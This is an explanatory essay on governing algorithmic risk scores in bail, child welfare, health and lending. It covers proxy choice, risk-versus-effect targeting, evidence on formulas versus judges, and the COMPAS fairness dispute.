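# Governing AI systems that score people and recommend what to do about them

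## From a risk score to a recommended action

A risk score is a prediction, expressed as a number or band, of how likely a person is to have some outcome, such as rearrest or default on a loan. For example, a defendant might score 6 out of 6 for risk of missing a court date. Courts, welfare agencies, hospitals, lenders and employers use software to compute these scores from records about the person, and their staff then decide whom to release, investigate, treat, lend to or hire. Some of the software also recommends a specific action for the person, such as "release with monthly check-ins."

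The developer of such a system (the "provider" in EU law) is whoever builds or sells it, and the deployer is the agency or firm that uses it to make decisions about people. The scored person is usually neither a customer nor a user of the software, and may not know it exists.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict an individual's future and making decisions about that individual based on the prediction. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 applications that could fit this definition. The number is likely to grow. The US Administration for Children and Families, or ACF (2026), announced $6 million in May to help child welfare agencies pilot predictive models. According to the state government technology news site StateScoop, eight states,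 the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation will receive roughly $600,000 each. Some plan to use the models to sort hotline calls, and others to guide foster placements.

### Four stages

Getting from a person's record to an action takes four stages. A model predicts an outcome, software turns the prediction into a score, a rule turns the score into a recommended step, and someone carries out that step. Each stage involves new choices, often made by different people. Two American systems illustrate this.

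Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has helped call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. The law lets the county choose whether to investigate or dismiss one class of these reports. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) informs judges' decisions about people awaiting trial.

**Predicting an outcome.** Designers must choose what to predict, and the available records limit their choice. Allegheny County wants to know whether a child is in danger, but no database records that directly. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that the model estimates the probability of a safety problem so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. Removal is a proxy, a recorded quantity used in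 place of what the institution cares about. The county's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score more loosely as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". These outcomes overlap but are not the same, since a child can suffer harm that never reaches a judge.

A research team led from Auckland University of Technology developed the model under contract to the county. The first version used nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014 and about 800 data features to predict whether a child would be removed from home and whether someone would report the family again. Later versions dropped the second outcome because a high score for it could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Dropping it could change a family's ranking even if nothing about the family had changed.

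The goal is what the institution says it wants to achieve, in ordinary words. The objective is the measurable quantity that the developer builds the system to raise or lower in pursuit of that goal. Allegheny County has several goals for the AFST, including missing fewer dangerous situations and making fewer intrusive investigations where maltreatment is unlikely. The first is a reason to investigate more families and the second is a reason to investigate fewer, and a prediction of removal provides no way to weigh one against the other.

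**Scoring a person.** Someone, usually the developer, then has to choose a scale. AFST scores run from 1 to 20. The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court and another for new arrest, and it may add a flag for violent arrest. Converting to a scale can lose a lot of information. In the *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* from Calaveras County, California, a person with the worst possible score for failure to appear is still 65% likely to appear. A judge who sees only "6 out of 6" might guess that the likelihood is much lower.

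Percentages can also be ambiguous. *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores*, by Cen, Siderius and colleagues, gives the example of a 20 percent chance of rain in Boston, which could mean rain for a fifth of the day, rain on 20 of 100 such days, or certain rain over a fifth of the city. A 20 percent chance of succeeding in a job is even vaguer. It may reflect the applicant's ability, or only the poor performance of the one previous employee with the same degree.

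Scores also don't transfer well between places. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for courts that use the PSA, says that a score of 1 on both scales corresponded to a success rate of about 90 percent where researchers developed and validated the tool. A county that adopts the tool does not know its own rate until it has used the scores and analysed the results.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) produces risk scores, and local policymakers decide what to recommend for each score. They write a grid, the Release Conditions Matrix, that matches each pair of scores to a level of release, and a table that lists the conditions at each level. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR) suggests that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, victim services and pretrial staff all take part. They have to consider how much monitoring the county can afford, and many places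 add an instruction to consider a higher level for serious violent charges whatever the score. The recommendation therefore combines predictions about the defendant with local decisions about money and the seriousness of crimes. Software can make the two hard to tell apart, because the *PSA Scoring App* both computes the scores and applies the local matrix.

Allegheny's rules set default actions. If the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" in place of a number, and the application pre-selects an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven, the screener sees "low-risk protocol" and the application pre-selects dismissal. The county sets these cut-offs and ages as policy and has changed its protocols over the years.

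**Carrying the step out.** The last stage is deciding whether to follow the recommendation. A judge with a PSA report may weigh the charge, the lawyers' arguments and the defendant's circumstances. In Allegheny, intake supervisors can override the default and regularly do, and the investigator who visits the family never sees the score. Lenders can instead decide to follow the model before anyone applies. Wang and colleagues recorded a claim by Upstart, an American lending company, that it fully automated more than 75% of its loan decisions. An AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of steps with little instruction, could merge the last two stages in many more settings.

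### Two rules for choosing people

Most of these systems ration something, such as places on a programme or investigators' time. There are two main rules for deciding who gets it, and a little notation helps to state the difference exactly.

- X is everything on record about a person before the decision, such as age, past arrests or earlier referrals.
- Y is the outcome. Here it is 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it does not.
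- Y(0) is the outcome the person would have if the institution did nothing, and Y(1) the outcome if it acted.
- E[ … | X] is the average over people with the same record X. Because Y is 0 or 1, the average of Y is simply a probability.
- t is the threshold above which the institution acts. It may come from the budget, or from a judgement about which kind of mistake is worse.

Targeting by risk means choosing people because their predicted outcome without the action is worst:

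act if E[Y(0) | X] > t

Targeting by effect means choosing people because the action should change their outcome most:

act if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t

t is a level of risk in the first rule and an amount of improvement in the second. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) writes the effect the other way round, as Y(1) − Y(0), because its Y is a good outcome that the institution wants to raise.

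The risk rule is much easier to use. As *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) points out, it needs only data on how people fared before the programme began, not on what the programme does. The effect rule needs both Y(0) and Y(1), and nobody observes both for the same person, because a family either got the help or did not. An analyst has to compare people with similar records who did and did not receive the help. That comparison misleads if earlier caseworkers chose whom to help based on something they never wrote down, such as a client's manner in an interview. A randomised trial removes this problem, but many agencies have never run one.

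In practice, many models estimate neither quantity. Liu and colleagues find that developers more often train on E[Y | X], the average outcome in past data regardless of what the institution did at the time. These predictions can become inaccurate when practice changes. If a court introduces services that reduce rearrest, a model trained on data from earlier years will keep overstating the risk. Liu and colleagues call such errors "zombie predictions", a term they take from Koepke and Robinson.

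### When prediction alone is enough

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, explain the point with two decisions about rain. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather and everyone knows it keeps rain off. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Liu and colleagues pair the umbrella with a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug. The doctor might know precisely how ill the patient will become without the drug but not know whether it will help.

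Prediction is enough when the institution already knows what the action does and needs only to predict something the action won't change. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of hip and knee replacement. The operation improves the rest of a patient's life, but it costs about $15,000 and requires months of painful recovery, so it is wasted on someone who dies soon afterwards. Using the insurance claims of older Americans, they predicted who would die between one and twelve months after surgery. They left out deaths in the first month because the operation itself might have caused them, and predicting those would have required knowing its effect on survival. In their simulation, giving the operations of the riskiest tenth of patients to eligible people at ordinary risk averted 10,512 futile procedures a year and freed $158 million. It also postponed surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients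 who would not have died. Someone still has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable, even when the problem is purely one of prediction.

A risk score can be enough for one decision but not for another. Detention keeps defendants from missing court almost by definition, but it severely restricts their liberty, so a judge considering it mainly needs a forecast of whether the defendant would miss court if released. Supervised release may mean an electronic monitor or regular meetings with a counsellor, depending on the county, and a high risk of missing court doesn't show whether either would help. Close monitoring can even worsen a person's record, because it detects more breaches of the conditions. Some courts have nonetheless used the same set of risk scores to guide both decisions.

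### Four people and two places

Suppose a support programme has two places and four candidates, and the agency somehow knows each person's chance of a bad outcome with and without help.

| Person | Without help | With help | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

With no programme, the agency should expect 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 2.10 bad outcomes. Targeting by risk, with t at 0.55, selects A and B and reduces the expected number to 0.78 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.78. Targeting by effect, with t at 0.10, selects B and C and reduces it to 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 1.55. Both rules use two places, but targeting by effect prevents an expected 0.55 bad outcomes, compared with 0.32 for targeting by risk.

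The whole difference comes from A, who is at high risk but gains little from the programme. If the people at highest risk had also gained the most, both rules would have picked the same pair. Whether that holds in a given programme is an empirical question, and the field evidence is mixed.

An agency whose goal is to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible should therefore choose B and C. An agency that puts the worst-off first would still give A a place, because A faces the worst prospects of the four with or without help. To prefer A to C, it would have to count each point of reduction for A at least 12.5 times as heavily as a point for C (0.25 divided by 0.02). Many people would find that weight too high, and some would refuse to weigh people's outcomes against each other in this way. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons to give help by risk, and ask institutions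 to state them openly. Once an agency has a goal, it can use the formulas to work out what each choice would sacrifice, but it cannot use them to choose the goal.

The argument changes if the two places are for electronic monitoring. Person A would now wear a device for a two-point reduction, and "worst-off first" no longer justifies this. Someone might still think high-risk people deserve closer watching, but that is a moral claim. Liu and colleagues say designers who believe it should defend it on moral grounds and not present it as efficiency.

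### What the scores stand for

The example took the "bad outcome" as given, but in real systems it is a proxy that somebody chose. The table below gives the outcome for four well-known tools. It follows the catalogue by Wang and colleagues, except that the AFST row gives the outcome in the county's later versions. COMPAS, the first tool listed, relies partly on interviews. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) report in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that most defendants booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire, which the software used to produce several scores.

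| Tool and developer | What the deployer wants to know | Proxy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (Northpointe, later Equivant) | Risk before trial | Rearrest within two years, or failure to appear in court | Whether to release a defendant, or what bail to set |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (Allegheny County) | Child maltreatment | Court-ordered removal from home within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
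| ImpactPro (Optum) | Medical risk | Health care costs | Whether to enrol a patient in a high-risk care programme |
| Upstart (Upstart) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Whether to offer a loan, and at what rate |

The gap between the second and third columns varies. A lender wants its money back, so repayment is almost exactly what it cares about. Rearrest depends on where the police look as well as on what the person does, and health costs understate the needs of patients who have had trouble getting care. The direction of harmful errors also differs between systems. A score that is too high can lead to an unnecessary investigation of a family, while a score that is too low in ImpactPro can keep a sick patient out of a programme meant for them.

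### Three questions and five positions

Governing these systems means deciding who defines the goal, and with it the proxy and the rule for choosing people. It also means deciding what human oversight applies (how a person can understand, question, override or stop the system) and who answers for the result. Responsibility is hard to assign when a developer chose the outcome, a committee wrote the grid and an official accepted the default.

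Five positions on these questions have serious defenders.

- Institutions should use scores where careful evaluation shows a benefit, a view close to that of Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, who calculate very large social returns for several such tools and call for more development and testing.
- Predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, as Wang and colleagues argue, until the developer shows how a particular system avoids its usual flaws, and some uses should be banned outright.
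- A human being should make the decision, and the scored person should have a right to challenge the score.
- The people whom a system will affect should help to set its goal, before anyone chooses a proxy.
- Governments should make binding rules now, before more capable AI agents take over the work of choosing and carrying out the steps.

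## The case for using scores and judging them by their results

Officials have to make predictions with or without software. A judge with no risk score still has to guess whether a defendant will come back to court, and a call screener without the AFST has to guess how much danger a child is in. People who favour scores compare the software with those guesses. They want institutions to keep a system if it leads to better results and drop it if it doesn't.

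### Formulas and expert judgement

The evidence for this view predates modern AI. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of combining information about a person to make a prediction. Grove and Meehl call them clinical and mechanical in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). In the clinical method, a person thinks the information over informally, perhaps with colleagues at a case conference. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction. Both methods can use the same facts, including an interviewer's impressions. For example, a parole officer could rate a prisoner's attitude from 1 to 5 and let a formula determine how much the rating counts.

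Meehl had only about 20 comparisons, and they favoured the formulas. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, concludes that his reading of the evidence has held up well. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. The formula did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Clinicians often did about as well as the formula but rarely did much better. When the two are about equally accurate, there is still reason to use the formula if it's cheaper. A formula also gives the same record the same score every time.

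But much of the older evidence on crime is weak. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews of tools that predict offending and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and that 89% had serious methodological limitations. Many didn't record anyone's prediction and used a legal decision instead. That is a poor substitute, because a judge may jail someone over a serious charge while thinking them unlikely to reoffend. The team therefore limited their new review, *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, to direct comparisons. It covers 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgments, and again finds that the tools predict offending better than unstructured judgment.

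These studies measure accuracy. They don't show that patients or defendants fared better when someone used the more accurate prediction. Whether people fare better depends on what the prediction is used for.

### What a decision needs from a prediction

Kleinberg and colleagues set out that dependence in the paper that compared umbrellas with rain dances. Let a be the action, Y the outcome and π(a, Y) the payoff to the decision-maker. A small change in the action then changes the payoff by

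dπ/da = ∂π/∂a + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂a)

The term ∂π/∂a is the direct value of acting. It depends on Y, so calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The term ∂Y/∂a is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal evidence. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so ∂Y/∂a is zero. A rain dance has no value apart from any rain it causes, so ∂π/∂a is zero.

If the action doesn't affect the outcome being predicted (∂Y/∂a is zero), the analyst can concentrate on accuracy. Economists usually want each coefficient in a model to be unbiased, meaning right on average, but that can produce poor forecasts. Suppose a model estimates one coefficient as 1, give or take 0.001, and another as 4, give or take 10. The second estimate is mostly noise, so shrinking it towards zero would improve the forecast, though it adds some bias. In machine learning, analysts try different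 amounts of shrinkage on part of the data and choose the amount that predicts best on the rest. In the joint replacement study, the researchers fitted their model on 65,395 patients and measured its performance on another 32,695. An outsider with the data could repeat that check, which is one reason supporters trust scores more than intuitions.

The assumption about causes needs checking too, because the patients most likely to die soon might have been those with the most to gain from a new hip. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for signs of this in earlier visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections, and found that these didn't vary significantly with predicted mortality.

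The paper's list of other prediction problems is less careful. It includes choosing restaurants to inspect, which fits reasonably well, and choosing the highest-risk young people for programmes designed to help them. Such programmes are meant to change Y, so by the paper's own formula they are at least partly rain dances.

### The New York bail study

Bail fits the formula better because jail prevents a defendant from missing court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares an algorithm with judges on bail decisions, and is probably the best-known evidence for this position.

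The researchers used about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge decided whether to release the defendant before trial. Judges released about 74% of the defendants, and about 15% of those released later missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so the researchers trained their model to predict failure to appear. They used gradient boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the results of many small sets of yes-or-no questions, each built to correct errors left by the earlier sets. The model used only information the judge also had at the hearing.

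Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those they released failed to appear. This suggests judges were misreading risk, but it doesn't yet show that the model would have made better choices overall.

Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court, so the model was trained only on defendants whom judges released. But a judge may notice things the record omits. If two defendants have the same record but one arrives with a supportive family, the judge may release that one and jail the other. The model would then rate the jailed defendant as safe as the released one.

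The researchers' main answer relied on some judges being more lenient than others and on cases reaching judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Since the two see similar people, the researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 and hypothetically jail the ten with the highest predicted risk. That leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judge, and all their outcomes are on record because the lenient judge released them. If fewer of them missed court than of the strict judge's 80, the model's selection was better. The method never requires a guess about someone whom every judge would have jailed, but it can only test rules stricter than the lenient judge's.

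To estimate what would happen if the model ranked every defendant, the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes for jailed defendants. They assumed that these defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, and tested how much the results depended on this assumption. They then simulated a rule that jails defendants in order, starting at the top of the ranking.

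| Simulated rule | Jailing | Failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Jail as many people as the judges did | No change | Up to 24.7% lower |
| Allow as many failures as the judges did | Up to 41.9% lower | No change |

The second rule would jail about 15 of every 100 defendants instead of about 26. A court could also choose a rule between the two and get some of each benefit. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear, so its headline figure of a 24.7% reduction in crime refers mainly to missed court dates.

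Judges may also care about outcomes the model wasn't predicting. A judge who seems bad at forecasting missed court dates may be trying to prevent violence, or to avoid jailing too many people from one racial group. The researchers therefore looked at other outcomes, and report that the simulated rule could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities in jailing.

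These results come from simulating a policy. No judge in the study saw a score, and the estimates assume that courts would follow the ranking exactly, whereas real judges can ignore it or follow it only for some defendants. The study provides good evidence that the judges' predictions could be improved on, but only a test in real courts can show how much of that improvement they would get.

The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The estimate does not establish how well the other judges predict. A court might therefore do better to give scores to the judges who need them than to treat all judges as equally unreliable.

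Some of the researchers who make this case also build the tools. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) disclose that the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency funded the University of Chicago Crime Lab to build a New York City algorithm that they discuss. This is a good reason to have someone else run the evaluation, though it doesn't make their results wrong.

### Finding discrimination

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that software can make discrimination easier to prove. They are replying to the common objection that a model trained on past decisions will repeat past discrimination. Suppose a manager turns down a qualified Black applicant and says that another candidate "seemed a better fit". The manager may be lying, or may not know what drove the decision. A court can question the manager but can't rerun the decision with an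 otherwise identical white applicant.

The paper distinguishes the screener, an algorithm that turns a person's record into a score, from the trainer, which builds the screener from past data. People make the important choices when they set up the trainer: which outcome to predict, which facts to include and which past cases to learn from. An investigator can examine each choice separately, retrain the screener with a different outcome or without a suspect input, and measure how much the gap between groups changes.

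The choice of which outcome to predict is often the most revealing. A hospital may have chosen to predict costs because billing records were the data it had. Liu and colleagues point out that institutions collect most of their data for administrative purposes, so a proxy like this is less a programmer's naive mistake than a natural result of how the institution works. An investigator can find the proxy because it is written down, whereas a doctor who makes the same substitution in her head leaves no record of it.

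The argument works only if the records exist and someone outside the agency can examine them. An investigator would need:

- the outcome the developer chose, and any alternatives it considered;
- the training data, with a description of whom they cover and whom they leave out;
- every input and every version of the model, with the dates of use;
- the score and recommendation for each person, what the official then decided, and what happened afterwards;
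- each person's race, sex and other protected characteristics, stored separately if the model doesn't use them.

Investigators need records of people's race even when a model doesn't take race as an input. Changing a person's recorded race can't change such a model's score, even if the model relies on a postcode that stands in for race. To detect this, an investigator has to compare scores and errors across racial groups, which is impossible if nobody recorded race. Investigators also need the record of what officials decided, since a fair score can still lead to discrimination if staff override it mainly for one group. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein accept that regulation has to secure this transparency. If a vendor withholds its data as a trade secret, an investigator may learn no more than they would when investigating the manager.

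### The score as a change in policy

Liu and colleagues accept the aim of improving outcomes but think developers usually measure the wrong thing. They write that most systems have benchmarks for predictive accuracy but no mechanism to hold anyone accountable for better outcomes. They propose treating and evaluating the introduction of a score as a change of policy.

Judging a score by its results means comparing it with what the agency would otherwise do. Liu and colleagues use Johnson and Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the manual rules and priority categories an organisation would use without a predictive model. In housing, Johnson and Zhang found that categories for allocating vouchers mixed several aims, including helping people with health needs, favouring those with local ties and rewarding the "deserving poor". Nobody had designed them around a specific housing outcome.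 A score could do better than these categories without being very good, but it could also do worse, for instance by ignoring health needs that they took into account.

The comparison can be written in the notation used for targeting. Let D₀ be the decision a person would get under the agency's current practice and D₁ the decision they would get with the score in use. Y is still 1 if the bad outcome happens, so the benefit of the score is

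E[Y(D₀)] − E[Y(D₁)]

Anyone who gets the same decision with or without the score contributes nothing to this difference. The benefit is therefore the share of people whose decision changes, multiplied by the average improvement among them. If a score changes the decision for 5 people in 100, and each of them becomes 20 percentage points less likely to have the bad outcome, the agency prevents one bad outcome per 100 people (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). If staff ignore the score, it prevents none, however accurate it is. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers mostly disregarded a tool that recommended job programmes based on their estimated effect.

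The comparison should include costs too. Ludwig and colleagues use the marginal value of public funds, which is a policy's benefit to the public divided by its net cost to the government. This ratio becomes infinite if a policy pays for itself, as a bail tool might if it reduced the jail population enough. Liu and colleagues ask agencies to count the total cost of ownership, including staff time, data and upkeep, and to consider what else the money could buy. The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that many American cities have used to rank homeless people for housing, takes a caseworker about an hour per client. That time costs money even if the scoring is automatic, and a city might help more people by spending the money on housing.

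A simple before-and-after comparison often can't isolate the effect of a score because, as Liu and colleagues warn, tools are often introduced together with other reforms. New Jersey's jail population fell after the state adopted a pretrial risk assessment in 2017, but the state was also trying to reduce its use of cash bail.

### What this position asks for

Taken together, these arguments imply a fairly demanding set of rules. For a county court that wants to use a pretrial score, they would look something like this:

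- **A stated objective.** Before buying anything, the court writes down which outcomes it wants to change, how it will measure them and what it will accept in exchange. "Fewer missed court dates with no more people in jail" is specific enough to test. "Better decisions" isn't.
- **A trial before wide use.** The court checks the score on its own past cases and then compares hearings with and without it, using random assignment where possible. The developer's accuracy figures aren't enough, because they may come from a different population. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which failed to identify 67% of patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.
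- **Audit access.** Independent researchers and regulators can examine the data, the model and the decisions, and the contract with the developer guarantees this.
- **Monitoring.** The court keeps measuring outcomes, overrides and differences between groups, since a change in services or policing can make an old model wrong.
- **A rule for withdrawal.** The court decides in advance what result would make it stop, and who has the power to stop it.

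Without a rule for withdrawing it, a poor tool can stay in use for years. In 2013 a federal department required cities to standardise how they assess homeless people, and many adopted the VI-SPDAT. Later evaluations indicated that it could underestimate some people's vulnerability and found worse outcomes for some groups. The cities were relying on the developer, OrgCode, to judge its own product, and OrgCode eventually announced that they should phase it out.

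### If agencies don't run the trials

The obvious objection is that agencies seldom do this, so in practice "use what works" means using whatever a vendor sells. Trials cost money, and an agency that has already paid for a system has little reason to look for evidence that it doesn't work. Some officials also think it wrong to withhold a useful tool from half their cases.

Small effects are also hard to detect. Suppose the score that prevents one bad outcome per 100 people reduces the rate from 20% to 19%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 25,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A fall from 20% to 15% would need only about 900 in each group. Few counties could detect the one-point fall on their own, though many could detect the five-point fall.

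Supporters have reasonable answers to some of this. Several agencies can pool their cases. An agency that can't train all its staff at once can choose by lottery which offices start first and compare them with those still waiting, so nobody loses access to a tool they would otherwise have had. When cases are randomised one by one, a screener who sees scores on some calls may begin to judge the other calls differently. Starting whole offices together reduces this problem, but an office-level trial needs more people in total because cases in the same office tend to resemble each other. A randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University ran for six years, so long trials are possible in public institutions. The federally funded child welfare pilots would be a natural place to try a shared design.

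None of these answers gives an agency a reason to look for evidence against its own system. Only a binding rule, or a funder that insists on a trial, would do that. Supporters who take this position's view of evidence seriously would also have to apply the rule to systems already in use. Liu and colleagues find that most of these systems have no accountability for outcomes, so agencies would have to suspend many of them, or at least switch them off in randomly chosen offices, until someone had measured their effects.

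## The case for presuming scoring illegitimate and banning some uses

Wang and colleagues would treat any system that makes decisions about people by predicting their futures as illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise, rather than rely on agencies to look for evidence against their own systems. An agency couldn't use a system without evidence that it was legitimate. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) goes further and asks governments to ban scoring in policing, welfare and migration whatever the evidence.

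### What counts as predictive optimization

A system counts as predictive optimization only if it involves machine learning, a forecast and a decision about an individual. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with college admissions. A college that admits everyone above a certain test score doesn't meet the definition, because it uses no machine learning. A college that trains a model to copy its admissions officers doesn't meet it either, because the model reproduces past judgments and doesn't forecast anything. A college that uses machine learning to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions meets all three conditions.

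The researchers single out this group because the rule that predicts best becomes the policy, whereas normally someone has to propose a rule and defend it.

Researchers imagine a state, "West Dakota", that drops its minimum driving age and gives licences to anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of an accident. Accidents fall at first. But neighbourhood and wealth predict accidents, so poorer teenagers are less likely to get licences, and some families move house to improve their scores. Teenagers who pass start to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Most people would reject this scheme at once. The researchers think that real systems have the same problems and seem more acceptable only because people are used to them.

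From their 47 applications, they chose eight that were still in use, documented well enough to study, widespread, and important in people's lives. Four are COMPAS, the AFST, ImpactPro and Upstart, whose proxies are listed in the first section. The others are HireVue, which assesses job applicants; EAB's Navigate, which predicts which students will drop out; Facebook's suicide prediction tool; and Velogica, which life insurers use.

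### The seven flaws

The researchers went through the steps of building and using such a system and identified seven flaws.

1. **An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.** COMPAS predicts who will miss court. A study that the paper cites found that simply reminding defendants of their court dates makes them more likely to come, and a court that has only a score may never consider this.
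2. **The proxy may not match what the institution cares about.** Facebook wants to know who is at risk of suicide, but its model predicts whether somebody assessed the user as high-risk. If the assessors overlooked some kinds of distress, the model will probably overlook them too.
3. **The training data may not match the place where the system operates.** The PSA's developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, which leads to too much detention.
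4. **Nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately.** COMPAS had access to 137 features of each defendant. Dressel and Farid found that it was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and that a simple model with two features did nearly as well.
5. **Error rates differ between groups, and adjusting the algorithm can't fix the cause.** Oregon withdrew a child welfare tool similar to the AFST after critics published evidence of racial bias in Allegheny's.
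6. **Scored people can't effectively challenge the result.** Mistakes in criminal records have led to wrong COMPAS scores, and defendants have no way to correct the information. A lack of recourse also contributed to the Dutch benefits scandal, in which a fraud detection system wrongly accused about 30,000 parents.
7. **People change their behaviour to get a better score.** The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that "a hungry person has a right to steal." Most can guess the safer answer.

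Wang and colleagues checked eight applications for seven flaws and report some evidence for all 56 combinations. They class that evidence as partial or circumstantial in 34 of them, including all seven for Velogica. Of the 22 combinations with concrete evidence, 12 involve COMPAS or the AFST, which academics have studied closely. Wang and colleagues blame the gaps on secretive developers and a shortage of research. That may well be right, but it means the case against the less-studied systems rests partly on analogy.

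The review also looked for flaws and didn't measure net harm, meaning whether defendants, patients or borrowers would have fared better under whatever the institution would otherwise have done.

### The COMPAS dispute

The fifth flaw takes some arithmetic to explain. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS's false-positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones (Narayanan, 2026, *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*). The false-positive rate is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool had rated high-risk. Defenders of COMPAS answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

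Both claims can be true. Suppose a tool gives each person a high or a low score. In each of two groups, 60% of people with high scores are arrested again within two years, as are 20% of people with low scores. The only difference between the groups is that more people in Group 1 have high scores.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| High scores | 60 | 40 |
| High score, new arrest | 36 | 24 |
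| High score, no new arrest | 24 | 16 |
| Low scores | 40 | 60 |
| Low score, new arrest | 8 | 12 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 32 | 48 |
| Rearrest rate | 44% | 36% |
| False-positive rate | 24 ÷ 56 = 43% | 16 ÷ 64 = 25% |

A judge can read a score the same way for both groups, but a person who will stay out of trouble has a 43% chance of a high score in Group 1 and a 25% chance in Group 2.

The general relationship follows from the definitions. Let p be a group's rearrest rate, v the share of its high scorers who have a new arrest, and s the share of its rearrested people who had high scores. Then

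false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × s

For Group 1 this gives (0.44 ÷ 0.56) × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × (36 ÷ 44), or 43%. If v is the same for both groups but p is higher in one, an imperfect tool can have equal false-positive rates only if s is lower in that group, meaning that the tool catches a smaller share of the people there who go on to have a new arrest.

A court could set a higher cut-off for Group 1 to equalize the false-positive rates, but then a high score would mean something different for each group. More data won't remove this conflict as long as the rearrest rates differ and the predictions are imperfect. The rearrest rates are also suspect because, as Wang and colleagues point out, heavier policing of Black people inflates their arrests. Even if a score means the same chance of rearrest for both groups, it may not mean the same chance of committing a crime.

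How much the gap matters depends on what the court does with a high score. Texting people a reminder of their court date would do almost no harm to the 24 people in Group 1 with mistaken high scores, but jailing them would harm them a great deal.

### Would equal error rates be enough?

Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper on predictive optimization, later argued that the whole debate about fair algorithms is misdirected. He asks readers to imagine that the journalists had found no racial gap in COMPAS. People could still object that courts were jailing defendants for what they might do rather than what they had done, and that defendants struggled to understand or challenge their scores. He says the argument about error rates has crowded out the argument about detention, though he doesn't insist that detention based on risk is wrong.

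His clearest example is hiring. Vendors advertise that their software has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent auditors check whether it predicts job performance. Journalists testing Retorio, which assesses applicants from video, got a much higher score for the same recording after adding a bookshelf to the background. Such a tool would be useless even if an audit found that it treated men and women equally. Employers also use these tools mostly for jobs such as retail and call-centre work, so the burden falls mainly on people with low incomes. Comparing applicants for a single job won't reveal this.

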